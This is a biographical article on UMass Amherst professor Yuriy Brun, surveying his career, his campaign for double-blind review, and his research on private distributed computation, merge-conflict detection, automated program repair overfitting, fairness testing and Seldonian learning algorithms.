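# Yuriy Brun, software engineering professor at UMass Amherst

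## Education, appointments, honours and present role

Yuriy Brun is a professor in the Manning College of Information and Computer Sciences at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where he studies software engineering. His research has covered private computation, program repair and bias in software, and in recent years he has worked mostly on proving programs correct.

Nearly all of it depends on the difference between a specification and a test suite. Suppose a programmer wants to find the largest number in a list. A specification states precisely what the program should do. For every non-empty list, it must return a number from the list, and no number in the list may be larger. A test suite is a set of inputs with expected outputs. It might check that the program returns 7 for the list 3, 7, 2, returns 5 for a list containing only 5, and returns 9 for the list 1, 4, 9. The programmer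 writes a loop that stores the largest number so far and replaces it whenever a bigger one appears, but sets the stored number to 0 at the start. The program passes all three tests, yet for the list −4, −2 it returns 0, which is not in the list. That answer violates the specification, which covers every non-empty list, but the test suite doesn't catch the error because none of its lists contains a negative number.

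### Career and present posts

According to Brun's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026), he earned two bachelor's degrees from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in June 2003, one in mathematics and one in computer science and engineering, and a Master of Engineering that September. For his master's thesis under Michael Ernst, he applied machine learning to records of running programs to find likely faults. He then earned a master's degree (2006) and a doctorate (2008) from the University of Southern California. His doctoral dissertation, supervised by Nenad Medvidović, was on spreading a computation discreetly over very large networks. It was a finalist in the Association for Computing Machinery's 2008 dissertation competition.

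Brun stayed in Los Angeles as a postdoctoral researcher until September 2009. He then spent three years at the University of Washington on a Computing Innovation Fellowship funded by the National Science Foundation. There he worked with Ernst, David Notkin and Reid Holmes on warning programmers about conflicting changes. UMass Amherst hired him as an assistant professor in September 2012, promoted him to associate professor with tenure in 2017 and made him a full professor in September 2021.

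As of August 2026, Brun co-directs two groups at UMass Amherst, LASER (the Laboratory for Advanced Software Engineering Research) and PLASMA, which works on programming languages and systems. In 2026 he became associate editor-in-chief of *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering*, one of the field's leading journals, where he had twice been an associate editor. He was on sabbatical from September 2025 to May 2026 at Archimedes, part of the Athena Research Center in Athens. He has served on the ethics review committee of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, every year since 2023.

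Brun says on his homepage that he has joined the firm Cyberonix as a software expert-witness consultant. His CV lists two litigation engagements between June 2024 and March 2026, the earlier one in a patent suit.

### Honours and paper awards

In 2015 Brun received a CAREER award, a National Science Foundation grant for junior faculty who combine research with teaching. The $597,780 grant funded work on improving software with models inferred automatically from the behaviour of running programs. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) made him a Distinguished Member in 2019, a grade between Senior Member and Fellow that recognises professional experience and achievement in computing.

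The software engineering council of the IEEE Computer Society gave Brun its 2021 New Directions Award, which recognises people who have turned the field towards a new subject, in his case testing software for unfair treatment. In UMass Amherst's *Brun Receives IEEE 2021 TCSE Distinguished New Directions Award*, Brun credits his colleague Alexandra Meliou with the original idea of measuring bias in software.

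Brun joined the 2025 class of 338 IEEE Fellows. Fellow is the highest grade of membership in the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, and fewer than 0.1 percent of voting members receive it each year. UMass Amherst's *CICS's Yuriy Brun Named an IEEE Fellow* gives his citation as "contributions to software bias mitigation and to software engineering automation."

Biographies of Brun give different counts of his paper awards. His August 2026 CV supports a count of seven: six distinguished paper awards from ACM's special interest groups and one best paper award from a conference on software architecture.

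- 2011: warning programmers about conflicting changes
- 2017: testing software for discrimination
- 2017: collaborative software design (the best paper award)
- 2019: the theory of serverless computing, in which a cloud provider runs a customer's code on demand
- 2022, 2023 and 2025: the automatic writing of proofs

Sources that count fewer than six distinguished papers are older. The UMass Amherst college biography, *Yuriy Brun*, stops at 2019 and lists three. The summary on Brun's homepage counts five, although the news list on the same page includes all six. Two other awards are counted separately because they honour papers for their influence years later. A 2007 paper on distributed computation won a most-influential-paper award in 2020, and a 2015 paper on the quality of automatic repairs earned an honourable mention in 2025.

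### Teaching and former students

Brun teaches introductory software engineering, project management for software teams and a graduate course on analysing and evaluating programs. He was a finalist for the university's Distinguished Teaching Award in 2016. In 2017 he won the college's Outstanding Teacher Award and held a Lilly Fellowship for Teaching Excellence. His student ratings are mostly above 4 on a five-point scale.

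Brun has seven doctoral students, one of them on leave. Five others have finished their doctorates, three of them with a second supervisor, and the group has three former postdoctoral researchers. He lists their present posts as follows:

| Name | Time with Brun | Present post |
|---|---|---|
| Kıvanç Muşlu | PhD 2015, jointly with Michael Ernst | Principal lead software engineer, Microsoft |
| Seung Yeob Shin | PhD 2016, jointly with Leon Osterweil | Research scientist, University of Luxembourg |
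| Brittany Johnson | Postdoc, 2020 | Assistant professor, George Mason University |
| Stephen Giguere | PhD 2021, jointly with Philip Thomas | Postdoc, University of Texas at Austin |
| Manish Motwani | PhD 2022 | Assistant professor, Oregon State University |
| Yixue Zhao | Postdoc, 2022 | Research computer scientist, USC Information Sciences Institute |
| Emily First | PhD 2023 | Postdoc, University of California San Diego |
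| Alex Sanchez-Stern | Postdoc, 2024 | Senior research scientist, dmodel |

### The campaign for double-blind review

Brun has also tried to change how his field judges papers. In 2015, most software engineering conferences and journals used single-blind review, in which reviewers know who wrote a paper but authors don't know who reviewed it. Double-blind review also hides the authors' names from reviewers. Computer scientists publish their main results at conferences, so acceptance decisions shape careers. The International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE), the field's flagship, accepted fewer than one in five submissions in 2015.

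In April 2015 Brun published an open letter, *A case for double-blind reviewing in software engineering*, urging ICSE's organisers to adopt the practice. Several researchers backed it, and he served on the conference's task force on double-blind reviewing that year. In *Double-Blind Review in Software Engineering Venues*, Bacchelli and Beller (2017) report that a year of debate followed and that ICSE then chose a "lightweight" version for 2018, in which reviewers learn authors' names after submitting their reviews.

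Brun's letter publicly asked ICSE for double-blind review, and many other people also pressed for it. Claire Le Goues, a frequent co-author of Brun's, had already helped bring double-blind review to a smaller symposium in 2014, as Le Goues recounts in *Double-blind review at SSBSE*. When ICSE 2018 explained the change in *ICSE2018 Double Blind Review Process*, the organisers cited "the considerable number of requests from the community" and referred readers to an essay by Le Goues, but did not link to Brun's letter.

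Some researchers strongly opposed double-blind review at ICSE, mostly on practical grounds. Bacchelli and Beller interviewed 13 members of the ICSE community and five people from fields that already used it, then surveyed 282 researchers in August 2016. Of those who answered the question, 46 percent wanted ICSE to go double-blind and 27 percent did not. People who care about a subject are more likely to answer a survey about it, but a separate poll of everyone who had submitted to ICSE 2016 found stronger support, with 63 percent for and 15 percent against. Respondents without tenure were about three times more likely than tenured professors to favour the change.

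The same respondents agreed with many of the arguments against double-blind review. The list of possible drawbacks had 31 items, far more than the list of benefits, though the number of items doesn't show how serious they are. Drawbacks high on the list included the trouble authors would have disguising work that builds on their own earlier papers, and the trouble reviewers would have judging how much such a paper adds. One journal, *Empirical Software Engineering*, had dropped double-blind review because many of its articles extend conference papers that the same reviewers have already read. Still, 74 percent of respondents said they would put in extra time as authors to make the system work.

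ICSE's 2018 rules required authors to leave their names off their papers, describe their own earlier work in the third person and avoid relying on websites or code repositories that would identify them. Authors did not have to rename their tools or change technical details. The aim was to keep the number of people who could plausibly have written each paper as large as possible. Few survey respondents had expected submissions to fall, and they did not. The *ICSE2018 PC Chairs Report* gives 502 submissions, up from 415 in 2017 but below the 530 of 2016. ICSE 2019 kept the system.

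The effectiveness of anonymization depends first on whether reviewers can tell who wrote a paper. Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, published in *Communications of the ACM* in June 2018. They studied three 2016 conferences: ASE, on automated software engineering, and OOPSLA and PLDI, both on programming languages. Reviewers were asked on the review form whether they thought they knew who at least one author was and, if so, to name the person and say what had revealed their identity. Only the conference chairs could see the answers. The team counted guesses in the first submitted version of each of 2,819 reviews.

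| | ASE | OOPSLA | PLDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 1,029 | 636 | 1,154 |
| Reviews with no guess | 86.4% | 70.0% | 74.3% |
| Reviews with no correct guess | 90.2% | 74.4% | 81.0% |
| Share of guessing reviews that named an author correctly | 72.1% | 85.3% | 74.1% |
| Papers with an author correctly named by at least one reviewer | 24.6% | 50.0% | 44.1% |
| Acceptance rate, papers with no guess | 21.2% | 20.7% | 6.8% |
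| Acceptance rate, papers with a correct guess | 22.0% | 31.6% | 22.3% |
| Acceptance rate, papers with only wrong guesses | 23.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

Between 74 and 90 percent of reviews contained no correct guess of an author's identity. Every paper had at least three reviews, so the share of papers with no correct guess was lower. For half the papers at OOPSLA, at least one reviewer identified an author. *Double-Anonymous Review for Robotics* (2024) mistakenly cites the study as finding no correct guess for more than 74 percent of papers, when that figure is for reviews.

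Reviewers who called themselves experts on a paper's topic guessed who wrote it more often than others but were not significantly more accurate, except that self-described outsiders at PLDI did worse. At ASE, reviewers most often based their guesses on the topic (75 responses). Another 31 responses cited obvious slips, such as a reference to the authors' earlier work, data or code, and 21 cited having reviewed or read a draft before. Better instructions to authors can fix the slips but can't do much about reviewers who have already seen a draft. Guesses were also concentrated on a few papers, with 13 percent of PLDI papers drawing 40 percent of all guesses there.

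Acceptance rates barely differed at ASE, but PLDI accepted 6.8 percent of papers whose authors nobody tried to guess, against 22.3 percent of those where someone guessed correctly. Le Goues and colleagues suggest that reviewers associate good work with known names and so guess when they like a paper. PLDI papers with only wrong guesses did just as well as those with correct ones, which fits that explanation. But nobody assigned guesses at random, and a reviewer who believes a famous group wrote a paper may rate it more highly whether or not the belief is true.

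The study has other limits, most of which its authors state. A reviewer who left the answer blank may have had a name in mind, and the question may have prompted guesses that reviewers would not otherwise have made. All the authors had chaired part of the review process at one of the three conferences, Brun and Le Goues at ASE, and all supported double-blind review before the study began. They are also the ones who reported that it added little administrative work. Later evidence from elsewhere is consistent with the study's findings on guessing. In *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review*, Shah (2023) found that most reviewers at a theoretical computer science conference said they neither knew nor could guess who the authors were. Shah also found that hiding names makes conflicts of interest harder to detect.

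The study measured only whether names stayed hidden, so it cannot settle whether hiding them makes decisions fairer. On that question its authors rely on other researchers' experiments, chiefly one at a 2017 conference on web search and data mining. It used two separate committees, and reviewers who could see names were 1.76 times more likely to recommend papers by famous authors. Some critics doubt that the gain is worth much. *Double-Anonymous Review for Robotics* cites one who calls the practice "review theater", a visible gesture organisers make instead of harder reforms, such as choosing reviewers and editors who resemble the people submitting papers.

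## Private computation, merge conflicts and automatic bug repair

### sTile and private computation

A computer that does a calculation for someone else normally has to read their data. In his doctoral work with Nenad Medvidović, Brun looked for a way to run large calculations on a network of strangers' machines without revealing the data to any of them.

The resulting method, sTile, draws on the tile assembly model, a mathematical account of how molecules assemble themselves. As a doctoral student, Brun also worked in the Laboratory for Molecular Science with Leonard Adleman, the founder of DNA computing. The model represents molecules as square tiles with a label on each side. A tile sticks to a growing crystal when enough of its labels match its neighbours'. The starting crystal, called the seed, encodes the input, the available tile types act as the program, and the finished crystal contains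 the answer.

In *Entrusting Private Computation and Data to Untrusted Networks* (2013), Brun and Medvidovic explain the idea by adding 10 and 11. The seed holds the two numbers in binary, 1010 above 1011, with an empty row between them. The first tile attaches at the right-hand end, where it touches a 0 above and a 1 below. It shows their sum, 1, and its left side is labeled with the carry digit, 0. The next tile must match that label as well as the digits above and below it. Tiles fill the row from right to left until it reads 10101, which is 21. Eight types of tile are enough for any addition.

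sTile replaces each tile with a small program running on some computer in the network:

1. The user's machine assigns every computer one type of tile, according to its network address.
2. It picks random computers of the right types to hold the seed and tells each one which computers hold the neighbouring tiles.
3. These computers copy the seed onto others, so that many crystals grow at once.
4. Wherever the crystal has room to grow, a tile already in place contacts random computers until it finds a tile that fits. A cryptographic protocol lets it check the fit without learning its neighbours' labels.
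5. When a crystal reaches a solution, a special tile attaches and its computer notifies the user.

Addition needs only one crystal. The extra copies are for problems such as 3-SAT, which involves deciding whether some choice of true and false values for a formula's variables makes the formula true. 3-SAT is NP-complete, meaning that a large family of hard problems, including many in scheduling, can be translated into it. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ combinations of values, and each crystal tests one at random, using 64 types of tile. One crystal cannot rule out a solution, so the user has to wait until enough random tests have failed. With three variables, the chance of having missed a solution falls below 1 in 10,000 after 80 crystals.

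The input is kept private by dividing it among tiles that each hold at most one bit of it and no information about their position in the crystal. To read the whole input, an attacker must control all the computers that hold one copy of the seed. If the attacker controls a fraction c of the network and the input has n bits, the chance of capturing a given copy is cⁿ. For s copies, the chance of capturing at least one is 1 − (1 − cⁿ)ˢ. A hard problem needs about 2ⁿ copies, so the attacker can expect to capture about (2c)ⁿ of them. That number shrinks as the input grows, but only if c is below one half.

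Brun and Medvidović calculate an attacker's chance of reading the entire input to a 38-variable problem run on about a million computers, treating the input as 38 bits. The chance is less than 1 in 10²² for an attacker who controls an eighth of the machines and 63 percent for one who controls exactly half.

This guarantee covers the input as a whole. Fragments of a few bits leak more easily, but Brun and Medvidovic argue that an attacker can't use them to rebuild longer stretches. The guarantee also fails if one cloud company owns most of the network, so they suggest spreading a computation over several clouds.

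sTile is much slower per machine than ordinary computation. They estimate that one private computer trying every combination would take about a year on a 38-variable problem with 100 clauses, while sTile on a million computers would take 2.1 days. That is roughly 180 times faster with a million times as many machines, so a private cluster of a few hundred computers would do as well. sTile is faster than a single private machine only on networks of more than about 4,000 computers.

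The million-machine figures come from calculation and simulation. The real deployments, on up to 186 computers, gave correct answers and ran about 1.9 times faster when the network doubled in size. All these comparisons assume that both methods try every combination, which good 3-SAT solvers avoid. Brun and Medvidović say that tiles can run the faster algorithms too, and they had already designed a set of tiles for one of them. They also say that sTile is orders of magnitude faster than homomorphic encryption as it stood in 2013, though homomorphic encryption computes directly on encrypted data and hides it from the entire network.

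SEAMS, a symposium on software that manages and adapts itself, gave Brun its 2020 most-influential-paper award for early work on this approach. Brun's CV also lists two one-year grants of $300,000 that began in 2013, one from the US intelligence research agency IARPA to develop sTile and one from its defence counterpart DARPA to test private distributed systems.

### Crystal and merge conflicts

At the University of Washington, Brun worked with Reid Holmes, Michael Ernst and David Notkin on a more everyday problem, conflicts between programmers' changes to the same program. Programmers on a team each edit their own copy of the code and later merge their changes using a version control system. If two people have edited the same lines, the system reports a textual conflict and someone has to resolve it. But it misses other conflicts. If one programmer renames a function while another adds a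 call to it under the old name, the system merges the edits without reporting a conflict, and the program won't build.

The group responded with speculative analysis, in which a tool carries out a programmer's likely next steps on a separate copy of the code and reports the results. Their tool Crystal merges a programmer's committed changes with each colleague's, builds the result and runs the test suite. It shows an icon next to each colleague's name, which is green if there is nothing to merge, yellow if the changes merge automatically and red if someone will have to intervene.

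Earlier tools warned people when colleagues were working on related code, which caused false alarms when the edits were compatible. Crystal reports a conflict only after a trial merge has produced one. It can still miss conflicts that the test suite doesn't catch, and it ignores uncommitted work. One member of a team can use it even if the others don't.

To find out how often such warnings would help, Brun, Holmes and colleagues (2011), in *Proactive Detection of Collaboration Conflicts*, went through the histories of nine open-source projects, among them Git, Perl and Rails, with 3.4 million lines of code between them. Of 3,562 merges, 564 (16 percent) had textual conflicts. Only three projects had test suites that the researchers could run. In those three they found 399 conflicts, and 133 of them were build or test failures that version control had not reported. Put another way, about 9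 percent of the merges that looked clean were broken. (The paper's text wrongly describes all 399 as merges that looked clean, but its table gives the right breakdown.)

In 93 percent of these conflicts, the two programmers could have merged without trouble earlier but had not. The researchers first calculated that a textual conflict lasted 9.8 days on average. For a longer version of the paper, *Early Detection of Collaboration Conflicts and Risks* (2013), they traced the histories differently and found an average of 3.2 days. Half of the conflicts lasted less than about 17 hours, and the longest lasted 334 days.

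None of this measures how much time Crystal saves. The histories show when Crystal could have warned programmers, but not how they would have responded. The 2011 paper describes the first reactions to Crystal as positive and leaves user studies to future work.

Most of the documented industrial interest comes from Microsoft, which gave the group $25,000 in 2010 for work on speculation and by 2011 was developing its own version of Crystal with the group's help. According to Brun's homepage, an independent study found the conflict work to be the most industrially relevant research from the field's top conferences in five years.

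That appears to be *How Practitioners Perceive the Relevance of Software Engineering Research*, a 2015 survey by Lo, Nagappan and Zimmermann. They showed Microsoft engineers one- or two-sentence summaries of 571 papers and asked how important each idea was, collecting 17,913 ratings from 512 people. The summary with the highest share of "essential" ratings described an approach for finding conflicts early and closely matched the wording of the 2011 paper's abstract. Of the 39 engineers who rated it, 62 percent called it essential.

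"Most relevant" is a generous reading of that result. Conflict detection scored 85 percent. The runner-up, a technique for finding performance bugs, scored 60 percent from 30 engineers, all of whom thought it at least worthwhile. Lo and colleagues say they did not intend to rank papers, and they did not ask whether anyone would adopt the ideas. The survey is good evidence that engineers at one large company recognised the problem as one they had, but it doesn't show that they used Crystal.

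### Automated program repair

Automated program repair goes a step further than warning about faults. It changes a faulty program until the program passes its test suite. GenProg, a well-known repair tool that Claire Le Goues helped to build, works by generating patches and testing them:

1. It runs the tests and notes which parts of the program the failing tests use, since the fault is probably there.
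2. It makes a batch of random patches that delete code in those places or copy in code from elsewhere in the same program.
3. It scores each patch by the tests the patched program passes.
4. It favours the better patches, combines and changes them at random, and tests again.
5. It stops when a patch passes every test or time runs out.

Copying code from elsewhere in the same program can work because programs are repetitive, and a programmer who got something wrong in one place has often got it right in another. GenProg had produced patches for 55 of 105 bugs in C programs. Like most such results at the time, that figure counted a bug as fixed if the patched program passed the same tests GenProg had used to create the patch.

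A patch can pass those tests and still be wrong, which is called patch overfitting. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, a study by Brun, Le Goues and two co-authors, give an example from a homework exercise. Students had to write a function that returns the median, or middle value, of three numbers. One student's version was nearly right but returned nothing when the second number was the smallest and the first the largest. GenProg received six tests, one of which exposed the fault, and found a patch that passed all six. The patch also made the program worse:

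| Input | Correct answer | Student's program | After GenProg's patch | Did GenProg have this test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 1 | 1 | No answer | 1 | Yes |
| 8, 2, 6 | 6 | No answer | 6 | No |
| 6, 2, 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 | No |
| 8, 6, 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 | No |

The patch made the program return the third number in most cases where the second was smaller than the first. Only one of the six tests had a second number smaller than the first, and the third number happened to be the correct answer in that test, so the shortcut didn't cause any test to fail.

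In a run from a different random starting point, GenProg changed the program to return the third number only after ruling out the other two. That patch is correct for every input, although the paper faults it for some equality checks that are in fact harmless.

The study measured how common overfitting was by withholding some tests from the repair tools. It used 998 faulty versions of six small C programs, submitted by students in an introductory class at the University of California, Davis. Each exercise had one test suite that the instructor wrote from the specification and another that a tool generated from a correct solution. The researchers used the instructor's tests to repair the programs with GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, a simpler tool that tries single random edits. They then ran the patched programs on the generated tests.

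GenProg found a patch for 60 percent of the faulty programs it was run on, and TrpAutoRepair for 57 percent. By design, every patch passed all the tests given to the tool, but the median patched program passed only 75 percent of the tests withheld from it.

Some of those failures came from the student's own mistakes, which the patch had not fixed. But when a program already passed most of its tests, both tools were more likely to break working behaviour than to fix anything. This is a problem for the technique because software in daily use passes most of its tests. On programs that failed many tests, the tools did more good than harm.

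Patches overfit less when the repair tools had more of the instructor's tests to work from, and overfit much more when the tools worked from the generated tests. Neither trimming patches to their smallest form nor combining the answers of several GenProg patches by vote made a difference. In later experiments on Java programs, giving repair tools extra, automatically generated tests changed the patches but rarely eliminated the overfitting ones.

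The students' final submissions also overfit when Smith and colleagues ran them on the held-back tests, and the difference from the tools was not statistically significant. The students were beginners, though, and their programs were about 20 lines each. The researchers chose small programs because they needed many faults, each with two thorough test suites, and they warn that the results may not apply to large software.

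Le, Thung and colleagues, including Le Goues, tested tools that work out a patch by logical analysis of the code rather than by random search. On the same student programs and a second collection, these tools also overfit, in several ways.

Brun's lecture slides, *Repairing Automated Repair* (2023), compare the problem to the cobra effect, named after a story in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. Repair tools are rewarded for passing tests, so they can produce patches that pass the tests without fixing the bug.

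Brun and his colleagues have tried to give repair tools information beyond tests. He, Le Goues and Kathryn Stolee held a $1.27 million National Science Foundation grant from 2016 to 2022 for repair by semantic code search, which looks for existing code that behaves as required. In 2023 he and his former student Manish Motwani published a method that uses bug reports alongside tests.

An imperfect repair tool might still be useful if a programmer checks its suggestions. In 2024 Brun, Hadeel Eladawy and Le Goues published *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For? Not Absolutely Nothing!*, a controlled study of 40 developers debugging with suggested patches. The question has to be tested with people because the answer depends on how carefully they check. In the median example, a developer who reads the bad patch closely may spot the shortcut, but one who trusts the six passing tests will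 accept it.

Language models can write code that appears nowhere in the program they are repairing, which removes one of GenProg's limits, but someone still has to judge the result. GenProg's good and bad patches for the median function both passed all six tests, so those tests could not have been used to tell them apart, even if a person or a language model had written them. As models make patches easier to produce, deciding which to trust becomes a larger part of the work. Brun, Le Goues and three co-authors discuss the wider subject in a 2026 research roadmap, *Automatically Engineering Trusted Software*, and much of Brun's own recent research replaces tests with mathematical proof, which is a stronger check.

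## Fairness testing and machine learning with safety guarantees

### Themis and causal discrimination

An ordinary software test needs an expected output. That makes it hard to test lending software for bias, because often nobody can say whether a particular applicant should get a loan. In *Fairness Testing* (2017), Galhotra, Brun and Meliou avoid this problem by running the software on an applicant, changing only the applicant's race or gender, and running it again. If the decision changes, the software has treated two otherwise identical people differently, whichever decision was right.

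They call this causal discrimination. A program's causal score is the share of possible inputs for which changing the protected attribute changes the output. Most earlier work measured what they call group discrimination, the difference in how often groups receive a given outcome. If a program approves 40 percent of applicants over 40 and 30 percent of younger ones, its group score for age is 10 percent.

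Their tool, Themis, makes up its own test inputs. The user supplies the program, a list of its inputs with the values each can take, the attributes to test and an acceptable margin of error. To measure causal discrimination, Themis then works as follows:

1. It invents an applicant by choosing random values for every attribute that is not under test.
2. It runs the program on that applicant with different values of the tested attribute, such as male and female.
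3. It counts the applicant as a case of discrimination if the decision changes.
4. It repeats this until the margin of error is small enough.

Suppose Themis generates 1,000 loan applicants, and 120 of them get a different decision when only gender changes. The causal score is 12 percent. The margin of error is z√(p(1 − p)/r), where p is the score, r is the number of applicants and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. In this example, it is about two percentage points.

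A program can have a high causal score and a group score of zero. Angell, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Themis*, a paper on the tool's second version, include a toy loan program with invented races that shows how:

| Applicant's income | Green or orange applicants | All other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 or less | Deny | Approve |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | Approve | Deny |
| Over $100,000 | Approve | Approve |

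If the three income brackets are equally common, the program approves two thirds of applicants of every race, so its group score for race is zero. But race determines the outcome in two of the three brackets, and Themis measured a causal score of 66.9 percent.

Galhotra and colleagues tried Themis on 20 versions of eight programs. Some used US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and others used German records to predict whether a person was a good credit risk. Twelve versions used published methods for avoiding discrimination by race or gender, and the other eight used standard machine learning.

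One of the fairness methods, a decision tree trained on the census data not to discriminate by gender, had a group score of only 0.52 percent for gender, but its causal scores were 11.27 percent for gender and 38.40 percent for race. None of the eight standard versions had a causal score above 3 percent for either attribute, which suggests that forbidding one kind of discrimination can make another kind worse.

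According to the paper's abstract, techniques for removing discrimination sometimes discriminate against as much as 98 percent of a set of inputs, but that figure comes from one of the standard programs. For 98.1 percent of inputs, some change of race and country together altered that program's prediction, while changing race alone did so for only 0.05 percent. An input counts if any combination of the chosen attributes changes the output, so adding attributes can raise the score but never lower it.

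Because of that rule, once a set of attributes exceeds the user's limit, Themis can skip every larger set containing it, which must exceed the limit too. In the search for causal discrimination, this cut the number of tests by an average factor of 148, but the factor ranged from 1.2 to 735. The geometric mean, which a few large values affect less, was 26.

Themis calculates all these scores using invented people whose traits it chooses at random, including combinations that rarely occur in life. A score of 11 percent therefore does not mean that the program would treat 11 percent of real applicants differently.

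### Proxies and conflicting definitions

Changing one attribute at a time also misses proxies. A lender might ignore race but reject everyone from certain postcodes, and so turn away far more people of one race than another. Its causal score for race would be zero, because changing an applicant's race while keeping the postcode doesn't change the decision.

Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge the problem, citing Amazon's choice of areas for free same-day delivery in 2016, which left out minority neighbourhoods although the software did not explicitly consider race. They propose measuring "apparent discrimination" by calculating the scores on inputs that resemble the program's real users. A group score calculated this way would expose the postcode rule, but a causal score still would not. They did not evaluate this use of Themis.

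A year later, *Software Fairness* (Brun and Meliou, 2018) still listed correlated attributes among the things automatic test generation did not handle. *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models* (Chockler and Halpern) includes proxies among the issues a regulator would have to face before certifying a bank's software as fair.

A lender that measures both kinds of discrimination must still decide what to do about them. Suppose race and income are correlated, and a bank lends to everyone above a certain income. It treats applicants the same if they differ only in race, but approves a larger share of one race. To equalise the shares, it would have to reject some applicants of one race while approving lower-income applicants of another. Brun and Meliou conclude that engineers and their clients must choose a definition of fairness for each system, and that they need better guidance on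 how to choose.

This is partly why Brun and Meliou call fair software a problem "squarely in the software engineering domain". They point out that bias can come from vague requirements, poor design and ordinary bugs, as well as from the biased data that machine learning researchers were already studying. They cite E-Verify, the US government system that employers use to check whether new staff may work. Errors in the underlying databases, which a better learning algorithm would not have corrected, led it to reject naturalised citizens 30 times as often as people born in the country. Brun and Meliou want engineers to consider fairness from the start, as they do security, and to keep testing for it as the software changes. Brun told Route Fifty (2017), a news site for state and local government, that many developers and users were unaware of the bias.

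Brun's CV lists two National Science Foundation grants with Meliou for the work that helped earn him his New Directions Award and IEEE Fellowship. The first was $131,230 in 2017 to try out fairness testing, and the second was $1,107,329 from 2018 to 2024 for a larger project. Google, Facebook, Oracle, Dolby and Kosa.ai gave about $500,000 between 2019 and 2023 for research on bias and fairness.

### Seldonian algorithms

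Themis can find discrimination but cannot remove it. Brun's other main collaborator on fairness, Philip Thomas of UMass Amherst, works on learning algorithms that limit bad behaviour while they are choosing a model. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, published in *Science* in 2019, set out the general method. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction. A Seldonian algorithm must satisfy this condition:

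Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

- **D** is the training data, which is the only random element in the formula.
- **a** is the learning algorithm, and **a(D)** is the model it returns when trained on D.
- **g** measures the behaviour that the user wants to limit. A value above zero means that the model breaks the limit.
- **δ** is the largest chance of breaking the limit that the user will accept.

A university that predicts students' grades might define g as the gap between the model's average errors for men and for women, minus 0.05, so that a model breaks the limit if the gap exceeds 0.05 grade points. If many universities each drew their own data and ran the algorithm with δ = 0.05, on average at most 5 percent of them would get a model that breaks the limit.

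The algorithm is allowed to return no model, and such runs count as safe, so the 5 percent is a share of all runs. If the algorithm returned a model in only one run in ten, up to half of those models could break the limit.

A typical Seldonian algorithm has four steps:

1. It divides the data into two parts.
2. In candidate selection, it uses one part to find a model that performs well and seems likely to pass the coming test.
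3. In the safety test, it uses the other part to calculate an upper bound on g, a value that g will exceed with probability at most δ.
4. It returns the model if the bound is zero or less. Otherwise it reports "no solution found".

Candidate selection must not use the second part of the data, because a model chosen to look safe on one set of data may look safe only on that set. Brun's study of program repair withheld some tests from the repair tools for the same reason.

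One way to calculate the bound is Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent values between −1 and 1, it adds 2√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to their average. Suppose a candidate model's average on the held-out data is −0.05, just inside the limit, and δ is 0.05:

| Held-out data points | Average | Added margin | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.05 | 0.077 | +0.027 | No solution found |
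| 4,000 | −0.05 | 0.039 | −0.011 | Model returned |

Quadrupling the data halves the margin. With this average, a model needs about 2,400 data points to pass. "No solution found" can mean either that there was too little data or that no model could satisfy the limits.

Because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any bounded values, it gives a wide margin of error. Student's t-test usually gives a narrower one but assumes that averages follow a bell curve, which is only approximately true. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations quasi-Seldonian. Even a strictly Seldonian algorithm provides a statistical guarantee about average behaviour, whereas a formal proof of correctness covers every input in a program's specification.

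### Student grades and insulin doses

Thomas and colleagues first tried to predict the grades of 43,303 Brazilian university students from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods, including a neural network, predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The researchers then required the average errors for the two groups to be within 0.05 of each other, with about 95 percent probability. Two quasi-Seldonian algorithms stayed within that limit.

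Next they used the same students' data to predict whether a grade average would exceed 3.0, under five different definitions of fairness. Across 250 trials, the Seldonian algorithms enforced all five without a significant loss of accuracy, given enough data. Two existing fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each produced unfair results under at least one definition. Neither method guarantees that a model will stay fair on new data.

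The third experiment tested the algorithm on insulin dosing. People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals to prevent high blood sugar, but too much insulin causes low blood sugar, which can be fatal. The algorithm had to improve a dosing rule without making low blood sugar more common. On a detailed simulator of human metabolism, it found better rules after one to five months of simulated data and never returned a more dangerous one in 200 trials. A standard algorithm often returned more dangerous rules, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. No patients took part, and the researchers say that neither algorithm is ready for clinical use.

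Thomas conceived the idea and worked out the formal framework with Emma Brunskill of Stanford. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Brun and the doctoral student Stephen Giguere focused on the experiments with five definitions of fairness. Brun also helped write the paper, and his CAREER grant paid for part of the work. In 2023 he, Thomas and three co-authors presented the Seldonian Toolkit, software meant to help engineers build such limits into their systems.

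Someone still has to choose g, and the method cannot prevent harm that g does not cover. A model can also satisfy one definition of fairness while violating another.

### When the world differs from the training data

The guarantee also assumes that the people a model is used on resemble those in its training data. Suppose 80 percent of the training data describe men, and a measure of harm averages −0.10 for men and +0.15 for women. The overall average is −0.05, which is within the limit. If the model is later used on equal numbers of men and women, the average rises to +0.025 and exceeds the limit, even though the model has not changed.

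*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, including Brun and Thomas, 2022) presents Shifty, a method that reweights the data before running the safety test to account for a change in the population. If men make up 80% of the data but will make up 50% of the future population, Shifty multiplies each man's value by 0.625 (0.5 divided by 0.8) and each woman's by 2.5 (0.5 divided by 0.2). If users know only a range for the future shares, Shifty tests the least favourable shares in that range.

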